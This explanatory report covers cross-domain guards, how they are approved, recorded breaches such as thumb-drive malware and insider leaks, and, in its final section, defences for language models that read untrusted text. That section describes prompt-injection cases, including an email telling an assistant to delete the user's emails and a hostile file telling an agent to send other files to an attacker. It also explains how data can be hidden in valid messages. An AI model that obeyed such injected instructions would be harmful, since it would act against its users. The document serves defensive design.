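A guard is usually one part of a cross-domain solution, the system that controls what passes between two security domains. One of the most detailed public accounts of how such a system should work is *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency.

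### One message through a guard

Suppose a contractor files a delivery request with four fields: a part number from a catalogue of 10,000 parts, a quantity from 1 to 500, a date within the next 90 days, and a classification label, which is always "unclassified".

The guard first ends the network connection. The contractor's computer connects to a server on the low side of the guard. That server takes the request out of its network packets and passes it into the guard by a simpler protocol, typically through a diode. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this a protocol break. If an attacker sends malformed packets to exploit a flaw in network software, they reach only that server, not the planners' computers. The guard also checks who sent the request. It blocks all traffic by default, so a message from an unknown sender goes no further.

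Next, the guard parses the request, working out where each field begins and ends and what it contains. This step is risky because the parser handles unchecked data. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, published by DARPA, Bratus recommends that engineers write a precise model of the format and generate the parsing code from it, even if the format seems simple. The code should also check how fields relate to each other. For example, if a message states its own length, that number has to match the data that follows. If the code misses a mismatch, later software can end up in an inconsistent state that an attacker may be able to exploit.

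The guard then compares the fields with the schema. A request for 5,000 tyres fails because the quantity is out of range, and a request with an added comment fails because the schema has no field for it. The guard also reads the classification label to confirm that the receiving network may hold the message. This check catches honest mistakes, but a compromised program on the high side could label a secret "unclassified".

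If the request passes, the guard discards the original and writes a new message from the four values. Messages with the same meaning can differ in form, and a sender could use those differences to hide information. If senders could put the four fields in any order, their choice among the 24 possible orders could carry log2 24, or about 4.6 bits, almost three times as much as one of the checker's verdicts. The guard always writes the fields in the same order, which removes this information. The Australian guidance recommends checking the message against the schema after this step, so that the check applies to the version that will cross.

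A guard can release a simple request automatically, but other material may need a person's approval, especially when it leaves a secret network. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), requires agencies to keep a strictly limited list of people who may approve such transfers. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and can get worse as messages become longer or more frequent. Someone reading 10,000 one-word verdicts would have little chance of noticing that their order encoded a key.

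The guard logs the message and its decision. It also raises an alert or blocks messages when traffic exceeds a set volume, which limits how much small leaks can add up. If the guard rejects a request, it shouldn't give the sender any security-related feedback, because an attacker could use it to learn the guard's rules. This means an honest contractor who mistypes a part number may not find out what went wrong.

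If part of the guard fails, the guard should normally block everything until staff have restored it. For systems that can't tolerate this, the Australian guidance calls for a critical alert so that staff can switch to another method while they investigate.

The verdict goes back down by a separate path. Designers often use a pair of diodes, one for each direction, with different filters on each path. NCSC objected to simpler pairs of diodes because one program could control both flows. Independent filters between the two networks prevent this. Both paths need protection because an attacker could send malicious code up and have it send secrets back down.

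None of these checks establishes whether a message is true. A request for 400 unneeded tyres passes all of them, and so does a false "approve" from the checker.

### Why office documents are harder to check

A complete schema for the delivery request fits on one page. A word-processor file can contain formatted text, pictures, links, small programs called macros, and other files, which may contain more files. The filter has to extract each embedded file and process it separately.

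A document can contain content that doesn't appear on the page. *Cross Domain Gateway Filters*, a product page from the filtering software vendor Fortra, mentions comments, document properties and revision history. If a planner deletes a secret sentence before sending a report to contractors, the revision history may still contain it.

Antivirus software looks for known harmful content, so it can miss a new attack. The Australian Signals Directorate considers it more effective, where possible, to neutralise harmful content without having to recognise it. Content disarm and reconstruction software takes a file apart, removes whatever doesn't conform to the specification for that file type, and builds a clean copy from the rest.

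GCSB considers converting a file to a different format more secure than sanitising it, which removes active content but tries to leave the rest of the file intact. Turning each page of a document into a plain image, for example, removes any macros. It also removes everything else that depended on the old format, such as a spreadsheet's formulas. GCSB adds that some formats, such as the structured text format XML, don't benefit from conversion, though files embedded in them still do.

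Software that takes a document apart needs to understand the whole format, which makes the software large and gives attackers more flaws to look for. Britain's older pattern for importing data addressed this by dividing the work. According to *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from Glasswall, which sells file-cleaning software, one component converts the complex file into a simple format, and the system then verifies the syntax and meaning of the simple version. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes using software for the conversion and programmable chips for the verification.

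This division comes closer to what Anderson wanted in 1972, a mechanism small enough to analyse completely. A malicious document might take over the converter, but the converter's output would still have to pass the verifier, which only has to parse the simple format. The Australian guidance also recommends that components that process complex data be reset between sessions, so that each session starts with clean software.

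The Australian Signals Directorate says that as data becomes more complex, confidence in a guard's checks falls and the risk of leaks and malware rises. It therefore treats limiting the number of permitted data types as an important part of the guard's specification.

### Data hidden in valid content

Rebuilding a file can remove hidden comments and unused fields, but it has to preserve the information the recipient needs. A sender can hide data in that information too.

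Suppose a compromised program on the high side writes a report for the contractors, and at 100 points in the text it can choose between two equally good wordings. The report then has 2^100 possible versions, so the choice of wording can carry 100 bits, as much as 63 of the checker's verdicts. Three reports could leak a 256-bit encryption key. Converting the file to another format doesn't remove the hidden data, because the words stay the same, and a careful reviewer will find nothing wrong with the report.

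The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that guards can't fully prevent steganography, the hiding of data among valid data. Because there are "effectively unlimited methods" of doing this, it considers a cross-domain solution that handles complex data unlikely to eliminate the risk of theft, and says such a system "can only reduce the bandwidth of covert data channels". The directorate also warns against relying on "dirty word" filters, which search for forbidden terms such as the codename of an operation. These filters can catch a careless employee, but they won't stop someone who is deliberately hiding information.

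The admission is credible because the directorate itself recommends these systems for connecting secret networks. It applies specifically to complex data. A designer can count every valid message for the delivery request. There are 450 million combinations of 10,000 parts, 500 quantities and 90 dates, so the fields of a request can carry at most about 29 bits, whatever the sender tries to hide. Nobody can count all the acceptable reports in the same way. A guard for reports can make hiding data slower and harder, but its designer can't give a useful upper limit on how much could leak.

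### How the United States approves guards

The National Security Agency (NSA) oversees cross-domain systems across the US government through its National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office (NCDSMO). Adam records that the office began operating in 2017 and replaced an earlier coordinating office when it was formally established in February 2019. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the office sets the security requirements, oversees the testing programme and researches threats to these systems.

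The requirements are part of a strategy called Raise the Bar. They cover the design, development, assessment and use of cross-domain solutions that protect classified American information or that companies sell for export. NCDSMO updates them every year to account for new threats and newly discovered flaws. It publishes the full text only on Intelink, the government's restricted information-sharing network, so outsiders know which subjects they cover but not the detailed tests. Separate documents cover one-way devices, security assessments and the isolated networks on which companies must develop their products.

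The programme has made guards more complex. *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, from the guard manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense, attributes this to the focus on data flow and content filtering. Owl considers the new designs much more rigorous but expects effects on cost and performance, and expects some companies to leave the market. The added complexity also has a security drawback, because a larger system is harder to analyse, although several independent filters can protect a network even if one fails. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both layered protection and the simplest possible design, so engineers have to balance the two.

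NCDSMO keeps a list of approved products, called the baseline. A product must be on it before a Defense Department organisation can connect it to a classified network, although some Top Secret and special-access networks may use a different process. These are the main kinds of assessment that Adam describes.

| Assessment | What testers examine |
|---|---|
| Full laboratory assessment | Every feature of the product, including features the customer doesn't plan to use |
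| Delta laboratory assessment | All changes since the previous test |
| Regression laboratory assessment | Fixes for problems that a full or delta assessment revealed |
| Site assessment | The product at the place where it operates, or where staff configure it before installation |

A laboratory assessment takes months and includes penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the product, according to Owl Cyber Defense's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision*.

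An organisation that wants a guard goes through four phases. It first confirms that it needs one and chooses whether to buy, modify or build it. It then designs the complete installation, and a laboratory tests the product if necessary. In the third phase, staff install the guard and assess it on site, so officials can judge the risk of the actual installation as well as the risk expected from the design. The last phase lasts as long as the guard is in use, with regular software updates, compliance visits and a new accreditation every year.

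Building a new device is the most expensive choice. Adam tells developers to expect it to take "at least 2-5 years" and cost millions of dollars. Buying an approved product and giving it new rules or a new schema is usually the fastest, cheapest and least risky option. Modifying a product falls in between, because a certified laboratory has to test the changes. For the air base, this would favour loading the delivery-request schema into an existing guard, even if that guard also had video and email features the base would never use.

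American officials are also pushing organisations to replace local guards with shared services, which should reduce long-term costs. The Australian Signals Directorate is more cautious. Shared services can save an organisation from running several systems, but each additional connection gives attackers another way in and makes it harder to keep the data flows separate.

Mohseni (June 2025) reported in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* that software developers at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the US military's networks, could use a shared, approved Amazon system to move data between unclassified and classified environments. The system replaced a slow manual process in which developers often burned the data onto CDs.

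Adam traced NCDSMO's authority to a 1990 directive on national security systems and a 2022 memorandum, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* rescinded both in June 2026. Security Buzz's *NSPM-12 Rewires the Governance of America's Most Sensitive Cyber Networks* reports that the new memorandum gives NSA's director oversight of cross-domain solutions. Control therefore remains with the same agency. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems* adds that the heads of individual agencies keep ultimate responsibility for the risks in their own systems.

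### What approval attests

A place on the baseline means that a particular version of a product passed a laboratory's tests against NCDSMO's requirements. An organisation that wants to use the product still has to approve its own installation. When an updated version of Everfox's High Speed Guard completed its tests in August 2026, for instance, ExecutiveBiz reported that agencies could begin approving it for their own environments.

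Testing can find flaws but can't show that none remain, as Anderson argued about the far smaller systems of 1972. The certified diodes described earlier are simple enough to allow much stronger evidence that they have no flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate thinks it unlikely that an entire cross-domain solution will go through the directorate's high-assurance evaluation, but it encourages designers to use components that have been through it, such as diodes.

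Unlike the Fort Fox diode, a guard also changes after approval. Adam tells agencies that they must keep updating a guard's software for as long as it operates. The delta assessments exist because approval of one version is little evidence about code the manufacturer adds later.

Approval for one purpose doesn't extend to another. Under the Australian guidance, a decision to accept one system's risks doesn't automatically apply to the next, even if both use the same components. A guard approved for delivery requests could become much less secure if somebody added free-text comments to its schema, even though it would still be the same product from the same approved list.

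Weaknesses elsewhere can also undermine a guard that works perfectly. If the contractors' network has its own link to the internet, a secret that slips through the guard can travel much further than planned. The Australian guidance calls this a cascaded connection and advises owners to look for such links. Adam lists malicious insiders, accidental releases and supply-chain tampering among the remaining risks.

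Finally, approval doesn't rule out steganography. A laboratory can test whether a guard removes revision histories or blocks messages that don't fit the schema, but no test can cover every way of hiding information in a permitted report.

### The Australian and British approaches

Australia's guidance, last updated in 2021, emphasises the particular installation more than a central list. The owner analyses the threats, tests the design and presents the remaining risk to an official, who can authorise the system to operate. The Australian Signals Directorate offers a set of security controls but doesn't want owners to treat them as a compliance list. Connecting a Secret or Top Secret network without an assured cross-domain solution violates its guidance.

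The directorate also encourages organisations to ask whether they need another guard, since they may be able to use an existing one or reorganise their work so that less data has to cross. It warns that a guard is likely to cost significantly more to run than other systems of similar size, partly because it needs specialists with security clearances.

Britain took a different direction in May 2026. Its older guidance had 13 security principles. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* explains that each described a protection against a type of attack, and that assessors should measure a product against all of them for a specific use.

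NCSC's guidance *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross domain as a way to understand and reduce the risks along the whole route that data takes, rather than as one device that an organisation installs at a boundary to remove all risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* summarises the central idea as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones with different levels of trust.

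Under this approach, the air base's designers would begin with the delivery request and ask what could go wrong at each stage, from the contractor's computer to the planners' database. Separate functions in the pipeline would end the network connection, check the schema and rebuild the message, and they wouldn't all have to be in one box at the boundary. The same method could apply to a video call or to requests between two online services, both of which the guidance is meant to support.

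The Australian guidance differs from NCSC's partly in emphasis. Like NCSC's, it warns against relying on a single product, and it notes that a system's security functions may be spread over several components. But it describes a cross-domain solution as a recognisable system at the boundary between networks, whereas NCSC wants designers to consider the whole route.

NCSC also recommends the approach to any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer serious harm from a successful one. It assumes attackers can find or buy zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's makers, and can combine several in one attack. Digital Watch reports that NCSC's reasons for the revision include the use of AI to discover such flaws. This is a practical reason to use simple formats and small verifiers, since they leave fewer flaws to discover.

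Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that six new design principles replace the older set, which NCSC no longer recommends for new end-to-end architectures. NCSC is also retiring its patterns for importing and exporting data, including the one that separated conversion from verification, and will replace them with new patterns over time. The retirement doesn't mean NCSC found this separation unsafe, and a pipeline can still include both functions.

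The older principles remain part of NCSC's product assurance scheme for the medium term, so a British buyer may find a new architecture built from products that laboratories assessed against the old principles. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026), published a month before the change, describes one such assessment. NCSC was still developing its approach in October 2026, when techUK's *Cross domain* invited members of the British technology industry to a briefing where they could help shape the next stages.

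## Recorded failures and bypasses at separated networks

The separation between two networks can fail in four ways. Harmful or secret content can pass a check that works as designed, or the checking device can have a flaw. Data can also bypass the device, or someone authorized to handle the data can misuse it.

Most of the famous public cases involve either an authorised person or a route around the boundary. As far as is publicly known, no harmful or stolen data passed through a certified guard or diode in the cases below. They are therefore better evidence of how networks fail than of how well such devices work.

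### Content that passed the check

In 1983 Fred Cohen, who wrote the first thesis on computer viruses, began testing viruses on multilevel computers. These computers hold material at several levels of secrecy and control access to it with rules like Bell-LaPadula's. The viruses got through these controls easily.

Bell-LaPadula lets data move up, so a virus that starts in an unclassified file can spread to programs at the Secret level without exploiting any flaw in the access rules. It can then use a covert channel to signal back down. Defence researchers had worried about hidden code since the 1960s, but they had mostly prepared for programs that don't copy themselves.

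These were experiments, so no secrets were at risk, and the computers had no separate guard. The remedy is to check or rebuild whatever comes up from the low side, which the Bell-LaPadula model doesn't require.

### Flaws in the boundary itself

Positive Technologies' *PT-2022-14056* (2022) describes a flaw in several Forcepoint security products that inspect web traffic, emails and files. The XML parser in the policy engine, the part that applies the rules, accepted an XML feature that it should have restricted. The flaw's severity score in the notice is 9.8 out of 10, based on the assumption that an attacker could exploit it over a network without a password and do serious damage. The remedy was to install corrected versions.

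The notice reports a weakness, not an attack, and these are ordinary commercial products, not certified guards. But guards also parse structured messages, so this kind of flaw is relevant to them. A structured format can still be broad. XML has many optional features, and the air base's four-field delivery request needs almost none of them. A parser that accepts only those four fields has far fewer places for such a mistake.

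Most makes of car have one internal network for the engine and brakes and another for cabin equipment such as the radio, partly so that a malicious radio app can't operate the brakes. In 2010 security researchers found this separation completely inadequate. The boundary consisted of ordinary car electronics rather than anything like a certified guard. A stricter design would follow Biba's integrity rules, under which the radio could receive the car's speed but send nothing to the brakes.

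### Thumb drives on American military networks

In October 2008, NSA analysts noticed a program on a classified network trying to send signals to the outside. Nakashima (2011) reported in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* that the program, Agent.btz, had infected both SIPRNet and JWICS through thumb drives. Investigators thought someone in Afghanistan had probably used a drive on an infected computer in an internet café and then plugged it into a classified machine.

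Guards and diodes already connected some of these networks. For example, the Tenix diode described earlier was carrying material up to SIPRNet by 2005. But a thumb drive can bypass these devices. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs LIVE* that until this incident the Pentagon had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

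The malware was a variant of a worm that the security company Symantec had put in its lowest risk category in 2007, according to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010).

Accounts of the damage differ. Lynn (2010), in *Defending a New Domain*, called the incident the most significant breach of American military computers ever and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Some people who had worked on the clean-up told Shachtman they found this hard to support, and Lynn declined to give further details. Officials later told Nakashima they had no evidence that the malware had reached its controllers or sent them any secrets.

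That is plausible, because the classified networks had very few connections to the internet. The malware could arrive on a drive but had no easy way to send data back. However, the lack of evidence is only modestly reassuring, because the military monitored the network poorly. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and couldn't get an answer in more than a month. Investigators collected thousands of thumb drives but never identified the one that started the infection.

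The NSA took about a day to build a program that could shut the malware down on a test server. Removing it everywhere took much longer, because staff had to take infected computers offline and clean them one by one. Shachtman wrote that the whole effort took nearly 14 months.

In November 2008 the Pentagon banned thumb drives worldwide, and it partly lifted the ban in February 2010. Officers in the field objected to the ban because they had come to depend on the drives to download combat imagery and share reports, though no guard checked these transfers.

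A more lasting remedy came from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security policy for the US government's most sensitive systems. In its *National Policy on Reducing the Risk of Removable Media* (2010), CNSS told agencies to use removable media only where a mission required it, and otherwise to move data through secured network connections, including cross-domain solutions.

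Where agencies still needed drives, the policy set 15 minimum measures. One requires staff to erase and rescan a drive that has brought data onto a network before using it to carry data off that network. The measure works like a data diode, except that it depends on people following it correctly every time.

CNSS attributed the problem mainly to the networks, which normally couldn't stop malicious code from running, rather than to the drives. A diode would have carried an infected file upward just as a thumb drive did. A guard that accepted only short, fixed messages would have blocked the file, but also the combat imagery that officers wanted.

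### Malware built for isolated networks

The 2008 infection was one of many that crossed an air gap, the physical separation between a network and all others. The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 publicly known sets of malware built to cross air gaps, which spanned 15 years. Four of them became known in the first half of 2020.

All 17 sets of malware used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and all attacked Windows computers. More than three quarters relied on malicious files whose types Windows handled unsafely. Over ten years, Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handled one of those types. All 17 sets could spy, and at least one was also built for sabotage. The best-known example is Stuxnet, which was discovered in 2010 and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant.

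In about half of the 17 cases, the malware could only send information out. The attackers could not send it new orders, so it carried out a fixed list of tasks. Blocking incoming messages does not stop such malware once it is inside, so the boundary has to limit what goes out, as it must with a misaligned AI component.

In most cases, the attackers worked remotely, infecting an internet-connected computer and waiting for somebody to carry a drive from it to the isolated network. The evidence suggested that a few attacks relied on an accomplice on site who prepared the drives and collected the stolen data. These cases overlap with the misuse of permission, since the accomplice may have been allowed to enter the building.

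Researchers, notably Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University, have demonstrated many ways to send information across an air gap without a drive or a cable. ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using one and recommended that defenders deal with USB drives first, which seems the right priority for most organisations. The lack of confirmed cases doesn't show that these channels are harmless, because an attack that used one would be harder to discover.

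The list of 17 omitted an operation that was already more than two years old when the survey came out. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes that operation, in which a spying group targeted isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019. The same group attacked a government organisation in an EU country several times between May 2022 and March 2024.

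The Australian Signals Directorate points out that passing a drive between two systems bridges the air gap. The connection is temporary, so it gives attackers less opportunity than a permanent link, but it usually lacks a guard's content filters, detailed logs and checks on where data came from. The directorate therefore treats rules about removable media as a cross-domain problem, even in organisations with no cross-domain equipment.

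Story and den Besten call carrying data by USB drive cumbersome and insecure, and consider data diodes more usable. They suspect that high prices discourage wider use of diodes, and cite an industry report that found them less common than other security technologies, perhaps because of their reputation for complexity and cost. People are likely to keep using drives if the approved route is too expensive or too slow.

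### Authorised people

Chelsea Manning, an American army intelligence analyst, had permission to use SIPRNet. TechZone360's *Military Aims to Prevent Future Data Dumps* reports that Manning copied hundreds of thousands of files from the network to a CD labelled "Lady Gaga" and gave them to WikiLeaks. In late 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing 250,000 American diplomatic cables. The computer could write to a disc, so Manning didn't have to defeat a guard.

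An internal review in August 2010 had already suggested removing that ability from all classified computers. eWEEK reports that on 3 December the head of the US Air Force's network operations ordered staff to immediately stop using removable media on SIPRNet. According to iTnews' *US Air Force orders ban on removable media*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had linked the leak to efforts to share information more widely after the attacks of September 2001. Those efforts had given more people access to more secrets, so one person could leak far more.

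The Pentagon also increased its monitoring. By then, about 60 per cent of military computers were connected to a system that looked for unusual behaviour. In 2011 two senior defence officials said the department was watching how people used SIPRNet and had set up its first formal programme to check compliance with the access rules, as the Federation of American Scientists reported.

Bans and monitoring did not prevent the next major leak. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took highly classified documents out of an NSA facility in Hawaii on a thumb drive. The press reports quoted in emptywheel's *DOD, in 2015, after Next Big Leak* (2013) say the NSA supposedly barred such devices. Records helped investigators reconstruct the theft, including how many documents Snowden had downloaded and from which server.

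A guard can limit how much an authorised person sends, even though it can't detect whether that person has good intentions. If a guard had been the only way out of SIPRNet and had released at most 100 documents a day to each user, one user would have needed almost seven years to take 250,000 cables. The same limit would apply to an AI model with permission to send documents. It would do little to protect a short, valuable secret, and a user could bypass it entirely if the computer could still write to a CD.

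### What the Australian guidance expects to go wrong

The Australian Signals Directorate lists threats that designers of cross-domain solutions should plan for. The list covers attacks on the protected networks, the cross-domain solution itself, and the other systems it relies on. The table matches these threats to the closest cases above.

| Expected threat | Closest case |
|---|---|
| Malicious content passes from the low side to the high side | Cohen's viruses |
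| Secrets pass from the high side to the low side | Manning and Snowden |
| Malware enters the high side and sends secrets back | The spying tools in ESET's survey |
| Attackers disrupt or weaken the checking device | The Forcepoint flaw, though the notice describes no attack |
| Somebody tampers with the device during design, manufacture or delivery | None |
| Attackers interfere with supporting systems, such as monitoring, clocks or user accounts | None |

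The directorate expects failures that do not appear in these public cases. For example, a guard that relies on a central clock to release messages on schedule could leak information through their timing if an attacker controlled the clock, even if the guard's own software had no flaws.

Many of the expected failures are mistakes rather than attacks, such as users releasing secrets by accident, administrators misconfiguring a guard or forgetting to update it, and developers making poor design decisions. The directorate adds that the source of a threat is unlikely to matter, because a cross-domain solution should withstand threats from any source.

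The directorate wants the owners of each installation to work out what could fail, what the consequences would be, and whether any single failure would expose the high side. The American networks of 2008 would have done badly in this assessment, because one careless person with a thumb drive could start an infection that spread around the world.

### The limits of the public record

Few breaches of certified guards have been reported, but that is only weak evidence that breaches are rare. Organisations that use guards have strong reasons to keep a breach secret, since announcing it would tell the attacker what they had discovered. The American government kept the 2008 infection classified until Lynn's article almost two years later. Manufacturers may also prefer to warn their customers privately.

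If each breach of a guard had a one-in-20 chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of ten breaches would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Nobody outside government knows the real chance of disclosure. If it is anywhere near this low, we can't tell from the lack of reports whether there have been no breaches or ten.

The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Manning and Snowden wanted people to read what they took, so their leaks became public. A spy who passes the same files to a foreign government would try to keep the theft secret. Secrets hidden in valid messages are even less likely to appear in the record, because the guard's log would show only ordinary traffic.

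Malware on isolated networks is hard to count for a different reason. Security companies find much of the malware they know about through reports that their products send over the internet, and products on isolated computers don't send any. ESET acknowledges that this creates a significant blind spot. Several of the 17 sets of malware were active for years before anyone exposed them. Three are known only from leaked documents, and ESET has never found a copy of any of the three in use.

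Attackers in the recorded cases repeatedly used thumb drives and people with access, which tentatively suggests that these routes were easier than breaking through a well-designed boundary. That is mildly encouraging for guards and diodes, but it may only mean that few targets had such devices, or that successful attacks on them remain secret.

Attackers may also change their methods. Unknown software flaws have been scarce and valuable, as Story and den Besten explain, so attackers saved them for important targets. If AI makes these flaws easy to find, attackers will have less reason to go around a guard when they can break into its software directly. The past record would then understate the risk to guards with large, complex software.

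## Language models that read untrusted text in isolation

Guards work best on messages with a fixed form, but people mostly write in ordinary language. Suppose the air base's contractors stopped filling in the four-field request and sent emails instead. A language model could read each email and work out which part the contractor wants, how many and by when, but text in the email could also take control of the model.

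A language model receives its task and its material as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates the user's instructions from instructions in an email, web page or file. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), gives the example of an email that tells an assistant called Marvin to delete all the user's emails. If the user asks Marvin to summarise the inbox, Marvin reads this email and may obey it. The danger comes from the assistant's tools, which are functions it can call to send emails, delete files or fetch web pages.

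Developers have trained models to ignore injected instructions and built detectors to catch them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that these defences make attacks harder but guarantee nothing. In one study cited in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), attackers who adapted their methods got past twelve recent defences. Developers can also ask the user to approve every action, but Willison expects users to get tired of this and click "OK" as fast as they can.

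### A planner and a quarantined model

Willison assumes that an attacker can hijack any model that reads untrusted text, so his proposal splits the assistant into two models. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, takes the user's requests and has the tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison says developers should expect it to "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between the two models and runs the tools.

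Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. Finally, the planner instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text. Because the planner refers to the email and the summary only by these names, it never receives the email's text.

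If the planner refers to untrusted text only by a variable name, none of that text enters the planner. This is close to Biba's strict integrity policy, which forbids a trusted program to read less trusted material. But this arrangement doesn't protect whoever eventually reads the text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if the quarantined model drafts a reply to a hostile email, the draft could contain hidden private data or a new injection aimed at the user's colleagues.

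The planner also can't base a decision on a variable it can't read. If the user wants complaints forwarded to the legal department, the planner's next step depends on whether an email is a complaint. For such cases, Willison allows an exception in which the quarantined model returns one of a fixed set of categories through a narrow structured interface, provided that the controller checks the answer before passing it on.

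*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) develops this exception into a general method. The quarantined model may return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and items from a list the developer wrote in advance. It may also combine several of these, but the developer limits the length of any list it returns so that an attacker can't spell out a message in permitted values.

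They tested the method on three agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks). In the shopping agent, the quarantined model turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Each review can therefore produce 121 different results, or just under 7 bits. The planner receives only the median scores, so a single hostile review has little effect on a product with many reviews.

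The bug-fixing agent has to pass on more information. Its quarantined model reads a bug report and returns a category, file numbers and line numbers. A model that has never seen the report uses this output to write three repair plans. Another model, which has seen the report, judges the plans but can return only the number of the best one. That number carries at most 1.58 bits, as much as one of the air base checker's verdicts. If the judging model is hijacked, it can pick the worst plan but can't add one of its own.

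| Agent | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Jacob and colleagues used only one fixed injection against each agent, so the zero attack success rates would be weak evidence on their own. The design is better evidence, because a score or a line number can't contain a written instruction. This restriction didn't reduce the performance of two of the agents. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks, probably because bug reports explain problems in ways that categories and line numbers can't capture.

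### Enforcing a schema on a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes constrained decoding, in which a separate program finds the tokens that would break the schema and sets their probabilities to zero before the software picks.

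Suppose the schema allows only "approve", "refuse" or "hold", and each word is one token. The model gives "Sure" a probability of 70 per cent, "approve" 20 per cent, "refuse" 6 per cent and "hold" 4 per cent. The program rules out "Sure" and scales the other three up to about 67, 20 and 13 per cent. Even if an injection contains an instruction to write an essay, the model can output only one of the three words, though the injection can still affect which one.

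If the checking program is exact, any finished output has the right form. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that this doesn't guarantee that the model will finish or that its output is correct.

A developer can also describe the schema in the prompt, check the finished reply and ask again if it doesn't fit. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) considers such checks important even where constrained decoding is available, because applications often have their own rules. For example, the air base might require that a part number appear in the current catalogue.

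To contain the quarantined model, software outside it has to enforce the schema, because a hijacked model can ignore a schema that is only in its prompt. When a reply fails the check, the controller also has to keep the rejected text away from the planner, including in error messages.

A schema can enforce a strict format and still be far from narrow. Anthropic's developer guide *Structured outputs* promises output with valid syntax, the right type of value in each field and no required field missing. In its main example, Claude extracts four details from a customer's email. One field is true or false, but the fields for the customer's name, email address and preferred product accept any text, so a paragraph of hostile instructions in the name field would satisfy the schema. This matters a great deal if a planner reads the output, though it may not if the output goes into a database.

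### Valid answers can be wrong

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave simple problems with known answers to language models small enough to run on a phone. When only the prompt described the format, 61.5 per cent of the outputs fitted the schema and 19.7 per cent of the answers were right. Constrained decoding raised schema compliance to 100 per cent but lowered accuracy to 11.0 per cent.

In a separate test, one of these models had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with either method, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5 to 48.0 per cent under constrained decoding. All the errors under constrained decoding involved the length of the meeting. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model produced an entry for 180 minutes.

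However, one of the three small models in the main test did better with constrained decoding. Ray recommends letting a model work out its answer freely, then putting the answer into the schema. A quarantined model can do this safely if the controller discards the model's working and passes on only the final fields.

Larger models also produce output that fits the schema but contains wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents. Most outputs matched the schema, but even the best model got only 83.0 per cent of the values exactly right on ordinary text, and the best score on meeting transcripts was 23.7 per cent. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American". The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and they work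 for a company whose own model is in the ranking. Newer models may well do better, but checking output against a schema cannot detect a false value of the correct type.

No attacker was involved in these tests. An attacker who writes the document can try to choose the error.

### One model for each invoice

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that must find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounting department. In the simplest design, one model reads all the files and sends the email. A single hostile file could then contain instructions to open other files and send their contents to the attacker.

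In the safer design, called map-reduce, the agent starts a separate model for each file. Each model has no harmful tools and returns only a yes or no on whether its file is an invoice. The agent collects the files marked "yes", and another model writes and sends the email. An attacker who controls a file can at most cause it to be wrongly included, which they could also have done by supplying a real invoice.

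Using a separate model for each file provides as much of the protection as limiting each model to a yes-or-no answer. Suppose there are 400 files. With one quarantined model per file, a hostile file can control only the answer about itself. If one quarantined model read all the files and returned 400 answers, the schema would be just as strict and the total capacity would still be 400 bits, but a hostile file could change the answers for all the others and hide every genuine invoice.

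The model that sends the email must not read the selected files either, or an injection in one of them would reach a model with tools. The controller can attach the files itself and refer to them by number rather than by name, because an attacker may have chosen the names.

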